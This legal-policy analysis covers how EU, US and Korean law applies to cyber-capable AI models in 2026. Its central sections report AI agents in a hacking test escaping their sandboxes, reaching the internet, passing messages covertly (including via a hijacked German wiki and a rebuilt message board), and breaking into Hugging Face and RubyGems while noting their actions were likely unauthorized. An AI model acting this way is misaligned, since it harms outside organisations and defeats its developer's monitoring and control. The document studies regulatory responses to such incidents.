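OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. In the 2025 version, that level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

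On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), it promised access within days to paying ChatGPT users and companies that build on its models. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

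Anthropic had restricted access to the whole of Mythos Preview. OpenAI released Astra but restricted what most people could do with it, much as Anthropic had done by offering Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5. This makes it simpler to decide whether Article 55 applies in the EU. Once subscribers in France can use Astra, it is on the EU market and the article applies, however few people have the full version.

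It is harder to judge whether the safeguards in the public version are good enough. Astra's refusal to break into a network doesn't affect an accountant, but it may be a serious loss to a small software firm that wants to check its own product, unless OpenAI accepts the firm as a trusted user. If the safeguards fail, far more people can reach the dangerous capability than if OpenAI had limited the whole model to a few hundred partners.

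No law in the EU or the United States uses OpenAI's "Critical" level, but the label can have legal effects. OpenAI could face a penalty in California if it broke a promise its published framework makes about this level. As a signatory of the EU Code, it must also justify its risk tiers to the AI Office. And after a major attack, a company that had publicly given its model the highest cyber rating could hardly argue that the attack was unforeseeable. A cautious company might therefore hesitate to use the label.

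### Duties for software makers and essential services

Other EU laws deal with defence against cyberattacks. The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell software and connected hardware in the EU to design their products securely and deal with vulnerabilities throughout the products' lifetime. The NIS2 Directive requires larger operators in 18 sectors, including hospitals, power companies, water suppliers and banks, to manage cyber risks and limit the effects of incidents. Financial companies also have their own law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

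In the hospital example, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the maker of the booking software to fix the flaw, and NIS2 would require the hospitals to manage the risk, which includes installing the fix promptly. Both duties would apply whether a person or a model found the flaw, and even if the attackers used a downloaded Chinese model whose developer had never dealt with the AI Office. This is an advantage over the AI Act, which can do little once a dangerous model's weights are public.

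But these laws don't regulate the developer of the hacking model as such, or give a hospital the right to use it. They are also taking effect slowly. The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full only from 11 December 2027, although from 11 September 2026 makers must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. NIS2 is a directive, so it depends on national legislation, and in July 2026 the Commission was still calling on member states to adopt and implement it urgently.

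Open-source software is another weak point. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts volunteers who publish code outside any business, which is reasonable, since few people would volunteer if they had to take on a manufacturer's duties. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites figures from Black Duck, according to which 98 percent of codebases contain open-source software and about 80 percent of codebases in critical industries have a serious vulnerability. Black Duck sells tools for finding such vulnerabilities, so its figures may be somewhat high, but companies that use open-source code will still often depend on repairs by people who have no legal duty to make them.

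### The Commission's Action Plan

The Commission published its Action Plan on 7 July 2026, a week after the American export controls ended. Of its nine key actions, the closest to the Mythos dispute is a European "Blueprint" for access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, due by the end of 2026. The Blueprint should set criteria for different kinds of organisation, such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers. It should also say what the EU will do if a provider or a foreign government withdraws access, as happened in June.

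This would answer the objection that private companies choose their partners without public criteria, but only if the companies cooperate. The Blueprint will be guidance and will create no new obligations for providers, so Anthropic could still refuse access to a Portuguese power company that meets every criterion. The Commission connects the Blueprint to Article 55 by describing structured access as a possible way to reduce systemic risk. But Article 55 requires a provider to reduce the risk its model creates, and it would be a stretch to read this as a duty to supply the model to potential victims.

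The plan also provides for a secure platform, due by the end of 2026, where organisations can try AI tools on simulated infrastructure before using them on real systems. Organisations must bring their own access to a model, so the platform will do little for a bank that doesn't already have Mythos 5. For those without access, the Commission recommends starting with models already available, including open-source ones. This is sensible, since a model doesn't have to be the most capable to find an old flaw that nobody has looked for.

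The Commission believes models are improving faster at finding flaws than at helping to repair them, which favours attackers. It therefore plans a competition to develop AI that helps with repairs, and a campaign to match volunteer software projects with sponsors who can supply staff or AI tools. The American order addresses the same problem with a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs.

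Europe's dependence on American developers will take much longer to change. The EU is spending about €200 million on AI for cybersecurity under two research and technology programmes, while the Commission estimates that building European frontier models would require hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. The Commission also has a more modest goal, and expects in 2027 to support the creation of a European centre that can evaluate other developers' models, including their cyber capabilities. Until then, the AI Office will have to look elsewhere for much of the expertise to test a model like Mythos, even though it will have the power to demand access.

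## Summer 2026: agents leave their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Anthropic and Google have since disclosed that their models also entered the systems of real organisations during tests. Most AI laws apply to models that a company offers to others, but OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

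### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had reduced the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, but the agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way onto the internet and left messages for one another in shared internal software. Agents that could not solve their tasks began looking for answers on outside services. From 10 July they worked their way into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

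The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer, but they had read online that the test also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

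That period does not include the early warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

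Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models used weak passwords or unprotected access points to get in. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems by guessing login details, apparently treating the companies as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* mentions similar cases at Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot.

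The Hugging Face attack prompted a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (OECD, 2026, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation*). In Europe, lawyers and officials began to argue about whether the AI Act already applied.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) has a similar exclusion. But the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

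*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes the model because it was unreleased and the evaluation because it was internal, and Article 55 requires reports from providers of models already on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers also think the exclusion puts testing outside the Act.

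The Act's definition of a provider supports them, because it covers only those who place a model on the market. Article 55 gives duties only to providers, so strictly speaking a company has no duties under it for a model it never releases.

The exception for real-world testing probably doesn't resolve this. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. An example is a hospital trying out diagnostic software on consenting patients. OpenAI was testing its agents in a sandbox, not on Hugging Face, and they got out. The exception might fit Google's case a little better if Google deliberately gave its model access to the real internet.

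The European Commission insists that the Act applies, but it has given different reasons at different times. It told Soares that a provider's duty to manage systemic risk lasts from the start of the model's large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, until the model is retired. On this view, OpenAI should have assessed long before July whether its agents could escape, regardless of its release plans.

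This repeats the Commission's 2025 guidelines, and parts of the Act support it. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the Article 52 duty to notify the Commission can arise before training ends. If no duty could arise before release, these provisions would have very little effect.

But such duties make just as much sense if they apply only to models that a company plans to release. If a developer starts training a model in March and plans to sell it in October, it is reasonable to expect the developer to look for dangers in June. OpenAI's internal model had no planned release to prepare for. The guidelines can explain when a provider's duties begin, but they can't make a company the provider of a model it never places on the market, because the Act itself requires that step.

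The Commission also told MLex (2026) that internal use such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing "might constitute market placement". It plans to decide case by case. The guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. OpenAI runs these tests partly to decide which safeguards its products need, so the Commission could call them essential to its service. But almost every test a developer runs helps some product, so on that reading Article 2(8) would exclude hardly anything.

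The Commission would have a better argument if the private data taken from Hugging Face included Europeans' personal data, since the attack would then have affected their rights. But that argument would make the developer's duties before the test depend on what its agents later found. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately is not enough for legal certainty.

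The broadest claim came from Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Act can be enforced from the testing phase against a provider that suffers "a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market". The Act mentions effects on the EU market in its definition of systemic risk, but that definition describes the risks providers should look for and doesn't determine who is a provider. The Act also covers AI systems abroad if someone uses their output in the EU, but it has no equivalent rule for models. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox has not entered the market in the legal sense, because nobody has supplied it to a customer.

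Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute defends the Commission's result on broader grounds, telling MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Court of Justice might agree, because it often interprets laws by their purpose, and the exclusion exists to protect research, which does not require breaking into another company. But Article 2(8) ends the exclusion when a company places the model on the market, and does not mention harm to outsiders.

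The lawyers who think the Act does not apply to a model that stays inside the company therefore have the better reading of the text, but the Commission's position makes more sense as policy. Lagodinsky concludes that if the exclusion is that broad, lawmakers need to change it.

### One of the models was already on sale

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model is on the market in Europe. Article 2(8) excludes testing only before a model reaches the market, so it no longer covered tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

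Under the guidelines, everything a developer later does to its own model is part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI could argue that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards, which it had never sold, but this rule makes that argument weak.

The same rule might also cover the internal model. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says that its reinforcement learning began in May or June. If OpenAI built both from the same pre-trained model, the guidelines would treat them as one model, which was already on the market. Otherwise, the internal model would be a separate model that was not on the market. Whether the Act covered the model that did most of the damage could thus depend on how it was pre-trained, which had no bearing on the harm to Hugging Face.

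The answer could also differ between Anthropic's three cases. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), they involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, in tests dating back to April. In each case, a lawyer would have to check whether the model involved was on the EU market on the day of the break-in.

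*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not require reports of some future incidents. For example, it might not cover an attack carried out only by an unreleased model. Companies tend to test their newest models before releasing them, so the Act is least certain to apply to the most capable models.

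### Which incidents companies must report

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident can therefore require a report even if nobody is killed or injured.

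None of the four clearly describes a break-in that takes the victim a few weeks to repair. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have promised to report more. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, among the incidents they must report. The Hugging Face attack easily fits that description.

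OpenAI has signed the Code, but Meta has not. If one of Meta's agents had done the same thing, Meta could have argued that the damage was too small to count as serious harm to property. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems but not the separate duty in Article 55, according to the law firm Freshfields.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three American state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident". The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm. South Korea's law does not define a reportable incident. The table applies these rules to the Hugging Face attack.

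| Law | What a company must report | Is death or injury required? | Deadline | In force in July 2026? | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Any of the four results in Article 3; for signatories, also a serious cybersecurity breach | No | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Yes, though the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol; disputed for the internal model |
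| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not for deception, or for a catastrophe that causes more than $1 billion in property damage | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Only if it counts as deception, which is doubtful |
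| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | The same as in California | 72 hours | No, it applies from 1 January 2027 | No; the same doubt would arise in 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The results of the developer's risk management, which must include monitoring of safety incidents | No | None for a single incident | Yes, but the ministry is not imposing fines | No separate report required |

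South Korea's Act may not cover the internal model, because OpenAI never provided it to anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. South Korea was not among them, although it had passed its Act seven months earlier.

The Code's reporting deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so it had until 25 July to report it. Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said OpenAI told the Commission before it went public, so it seems to have met the deadline.

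According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a signatory to the Code then has to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after it resolves the incident. Its reporting has to include the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. The American laws require little more than the date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. Even if SB 53 did apply, California could learn much less from OpenAI's report than the AI Office could.

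### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes SB 53 as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. This omits the law's fourth category of incident, the only one that could cover the Hugging Face attack. That category applies when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

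KQED also says that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this is probably wrong. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking within the sandbox, and Arnold and Llerena argue that it was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company.

They have more doubts about the other two conditions. The agents may have used every route they could find without hiding anything. And the damage was so small that it is hard to see the incident as evidence of a disaster with 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

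Arnold and Llerena were writing in July. In August, OpenAI published details showing that the agents had gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers. An attacker with that access could have planted malicious code and done enormous damage, because many other companies download models from the platform. This condition in SB 53 depends on what the incident shows about the risk rather than how much harm it caused, so it now looks somewhat easier to meet.

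Deception looks harder to prove. The agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it, which suggests that they were evading OpenAI's controls. But Küsters notes that concealment was not the main problem, since the agents sometimes openly acknowledged in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. OpenAI could have read this reasoning at the time, but its monitoring did not pick out the important passages from a huge volume of text.

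This is a strange basis for a reporting duty. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network, copies its records and logs each step where its developer can read it. If nobody is hurt and the losses stay below $1 billion, SB 53 does not require a report. The duty might apply if the agent falsified its log, even though the harm to the hospital would be the same.

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers should report unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous capabilities and security failures even if nobody has been hurt. A state often needs a report to find out whether an incident shows increased risk, so it makes little sense to require one only after the company has established this. Officials could receive hundreds of reports about trivial misbehaviour, but Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine minor incidents in periodic reports. Companies could also send a brief notice first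 if a full report would slow down repairs. The remaining burden seems reasonable, since the present rule could miss the first known attack of this kind.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

Even under the broader European rules, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident is serious. The case of RubyGems, an online registry of software written in the Ruby programming language, shows why that decision matters. OpenAI's agents used the registry in May. The Brussels Times reports that RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. The public learned of OpenAI's role only in September, when independent security researchers published their findings.

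A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI did not send the AI Office a formal report. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

Soares says the AI Act required the missing report, but whether it did depends on whose account is right. If the agents used the flaw to break in, the incident was probably a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved. If they only misused a free service, the incident is hard to fit under any of the Act's four results. A four-day suspension is not irreversible, and the registry might not count as critical infrastructure. OpenAI could also say that the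 agents belonged to an unreleased model, which would reopen the argument about Article 2(8).

If a developer decides that an incident is harmless and does not report it, the AI Office may not know there is anything to check. Better definitions would only partly fix this. In the RubyGems case, the evidence came to light only when outsiders found it four months later.

OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident fits poorly as either a security breach or serious harm. Nobody seems to have lost anything valuable. But agents finding a way to communicate outside their developer's control is an early sign of the problem that led to the Hugging Face attack, and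 a regulator concerned about loss of control would want to know about it.

Reports differ about whether OpenAI told the AI Office. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed that it had, but a spokesman declined to say when. Both reports could be true if OpenAI filed after Euractiv's article or if the Commission was slow to confirm the filing. OpenAI seems to have reported the wiki but not RubyGems, and it is hard to see which reading of "serious incident" would include only the wiki.

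### Computer misuse law requires human intent

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Criminal laws against breaking into computers in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom apply whether or not an AI model is on the market, but they depend on what a person intended.

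The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems also requires intent, and the British offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorized. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state would probably have violated the American law if it had deliberately done the same to Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers intended their agents to hack, but only inside the sandbox.

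Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". That helps OpenAI, but a break-in can be a crime without malice. A student who breaks into a bank's network out of curiosity commits a crime because she meant to get in. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face, and nothing in the published accounts suggests this.

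The agents' own reasoning sounds much more incriminating. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but kept the goal of solving its task. If an employee had written this in an email before breaking in, it would be strong evidence of intent. But these offences were written for people, and a court cannot convict an agent. The EU directive can make a company liable if poor supervision allowed someone under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit, but only if the offender is a person.

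The outcome might be different if a manager knows that agents have repeatedly escaped from a particular test and attacked outsiders, but restarts it without fixing the sandbox. In Germany, intent can include recognising that a result is possible and accepting it, so a prosecutor there could argue that the manager accepted another attack. That argument would be harder to make in the United States, where being careless about what an agent might do is not the same as intentionally entering a computer.

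### Who can claim damages

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone intended the harm or that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the models involved in the summer's incidents.

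Hugging Face could not have used it anyway, because only individuals can claim compensation. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. If an agent sold in 2027 deletes a family's holiday photographs, the family may have a claim against the manufacturer, but a wedding photographer who loses her clients' pictures does not, because she used those files for work.

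A manufacturer also has a defence if it did not place the product on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that the product left its control against its will. This makes sense if thieves steal a chainsaw from a factory and someone gets hurt, because the factory never chose to sell it. It makes much less sense if an agent escapes, since the escape may itself be the defect. Gori asks whether it should be enough for a company to say it did not want the incident to happen, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it.

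The EU planned separate AI liability rules but shelved them. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, argue in The New Indian Express that this leaves a gap. Without those rules, a company in Hugging Face's position would mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which requires proof that the developer did not take reasonable care. Negligence law varies between countries and can make purely financial losses hard to recover. OpenAI's own timeline would be useful evidence, because one of the company's teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests in July before it understood the significance of what the team had seen.

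## August to December 2026: regulators use their powers

On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The Act's duties had applied to these providers for a year, but until then the Commission could only ask them to cooperate. By early December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies but had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

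### From a request for information to a recall

Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. Suppose the hypothetical Lyon company that sells a coding agent now has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, and a newspaper reports that its agents have broken into several German firms.

The AI Office would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents the Act requires the company to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach, but it must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn the company about fines for misleading answers. The Office asks for the logs of the agent's sandbox tests, and the company sends a ten-page summary instead.

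Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. It can do this if the company's answers were not enough to judge compliance, as is the case here, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks at EU level. On the second ground, it can start without first questioning the company. The company must give the Office access to the model, which can include the source code, over the internet or by other technical means. The Office may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

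The experts find that the agent escapes its sandbox in 6 of 50 trials. Under Article 93, the Commission can now require the company to reduce the risk, for example by cutting off the agent's internet access. It can also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. If the company offers suitable commitments first, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

| Power | Article | Condition |
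|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | The Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluate the model, with access to it | 92 | The answers were insufficient, or there are systemic risks at EU level to investigate |
| Order compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU | 93 | The order is necessary and appropriate |
| Require measures to reduce risk | 93 | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level |
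| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the provider | 101 | The provider intentionally or negligently broke its duties, ignored a request or answered it misleadingly, refused access to the model, or failed to take a required measure |

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can fine a company that ignores the first letter without testing a model. The text requires an evaluation before the Commission can order ordinary risk reduction but not before it can order a recall, which is odd, since a recall is much more drastic. A court would surely expect strong evidence before the Commission took a product away from thousands of businesses, so in practice a recall would probably come last.

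Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall also takes the product away from people who already have it. Both work for a model that customers use over the internet, because the company can switch it off. They work badly for open weights. The Commission could order Moonshot to stop distributing Kimi K3 in Europe, but it could not retrieve the copies people already have. Recall also does not help with a model that its developer has never released, because no customers have it.

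### What a fine could cost

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Lyon company has a turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is €600 million, or about eleven days' turnover. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Refusing to answer a request carries the same maximum fine as breaking the safety duties, so the company could not count on a smaller fine if it hid its logs.

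California can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Even at one dollar to the euro, the state would have to prove 600 separate violations to match the European maximum of €600 million. But the Commission must keep its fine proportionate, consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and hear the company first. The Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the fine.

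The Commission probably could not fine anyone for the Hugging Face attack itself. The attack took place in July, before Article 101 applied, and EU law generally forbids penalties for conduct that carried none at the time. But the Commission could punish a company whose safeguards were still inadequate on 3 August, or one that gave a misleading answer to a letter sent after that date.

### The first requests

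The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for a misleading reply to a "simple request", but not for failing to reply. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception, so a provider that ignored a request because of its title could be fined.

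Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The figure of more than 30 providers comes from a Spanish technology blog, TIC's en la Web. Its post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of letters, one about the risks of the most advanced models and one about copyright and transparency. The second set went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office or had not published a summary of their training data. The Code of Practice's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so many of the 30 probably received no questions about cyberattacks or loss of control.

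Providers of the most advanced models had to answer questions on three subjects, which Virkkunen described to the Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October and in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. Constantin reports that these were external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The security questions are closely related to what went wrong in July.

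Virkkunen later said in Lisbon that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but Article 55 requires testing and doesn't specify who must do it. The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code, which allows exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, so the Commission can hold them to it. Meta did not sign, and could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

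The Office has also given other people ways to report what companies leave out. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build products on other companies' models. These could have helped in the RubyGems case.

The Scientific Panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, can also send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert gives the Office a strong reason to evaluate a model, but the panel cannot order an evaluation or a recall. It can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work. No alert from the panel has become public so far.

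### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. The formal requests changed the legal position, because Article 92 allows an evaluation when answers to a formal request are insufficient and doesn't mention voluntary documents.

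On Friday 6 November the Office sent both companies a second set of questions. Virkkunen told reporters about them in Lisbon, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe and which models were involved. The Office was still analysing the answers to its first letters.

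According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since the incidents, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the models are harder to monitor, a company could follow the Code's procedure exactly as before and still learn less from it. Much of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face attack comes from reasoning that the agents wrote in plain language.

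Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That seriously limits what any request for information can reveal, because OpenAI could answer fully and honestly about every incident it has found and still omit the most important one. Virkkunen said other companies had had incidents too, but she mentioned November questions only to these two.

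She said that requests for information were the usual first step and that investigations were possible. EU telecommunications ministers then met in Brussels on 1 December (Council of the EU, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications)*). Luxembourg's ministry says that they discussed how the EU can anticipate and reduce the risks of advanced AI, and that its own minister asked for more resources and expertise at EU level (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Voices Support for Competitive European Satellite Solution, AI Cooperation*, 2026). Slovakia supported sharing capacity for safety tests across the EU, according to its ministry (TASR, *Ministerstvo*). Neither ministry's account mentions a new step against a provider, which only the Commission could have taken.

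### What the Digital Omnibus changed

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before the Commission's new powers did. The change most businesses noticed was the delay to the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. Lawmakers postponed the rules because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. They chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the standards, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns that companies should not expect more time if the standards are late again.

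A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore start selling a hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid the rules by leaving it unchanged. This exemption helps sellers of agents less than sellers of lifts, because few customers will want an agent that hasn't been improved for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

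The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms or search engines. The same officials can therefore examine a developer's model, the tools around it and the way the two work together. National authorities remain responsible for some fields, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. For example, a Spanish authority would still supervise certain uses of AI by a bank, even if one developer had built both the model and the system.

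Legal 500 adds that the Office can now carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies. Legal 500 describes these powers in connection with AI systems, so it is less clear whether the Office can use them in cases that concern only a model. They would be useful in a case like the Lyon company's, where an inspector could examine the sandbox instead of reading a summary of it.

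The Omnibus also added the ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December. A provider can breach the ban even if it didn't design its system to produce such material, if users can foreseeably do so without much technical effort and the safeguards are inadequate. A breach can therefore depend on what a general-purpose tool can do and how well its maker has protected it, which is unusual among the Act's rules on uses. No similar ban exists for hacking, though one could be written.

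Fines for breaking this ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For the Lyon company, 7 percent would be €1.4 billion, more than twice the maximum fine for failing to control a model that breaks into hospitals. On the day the ban began, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that undress people in photographs, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act.

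### Thirty-six evaluators and a consortium

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's slightly different figures of 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole AI Office.

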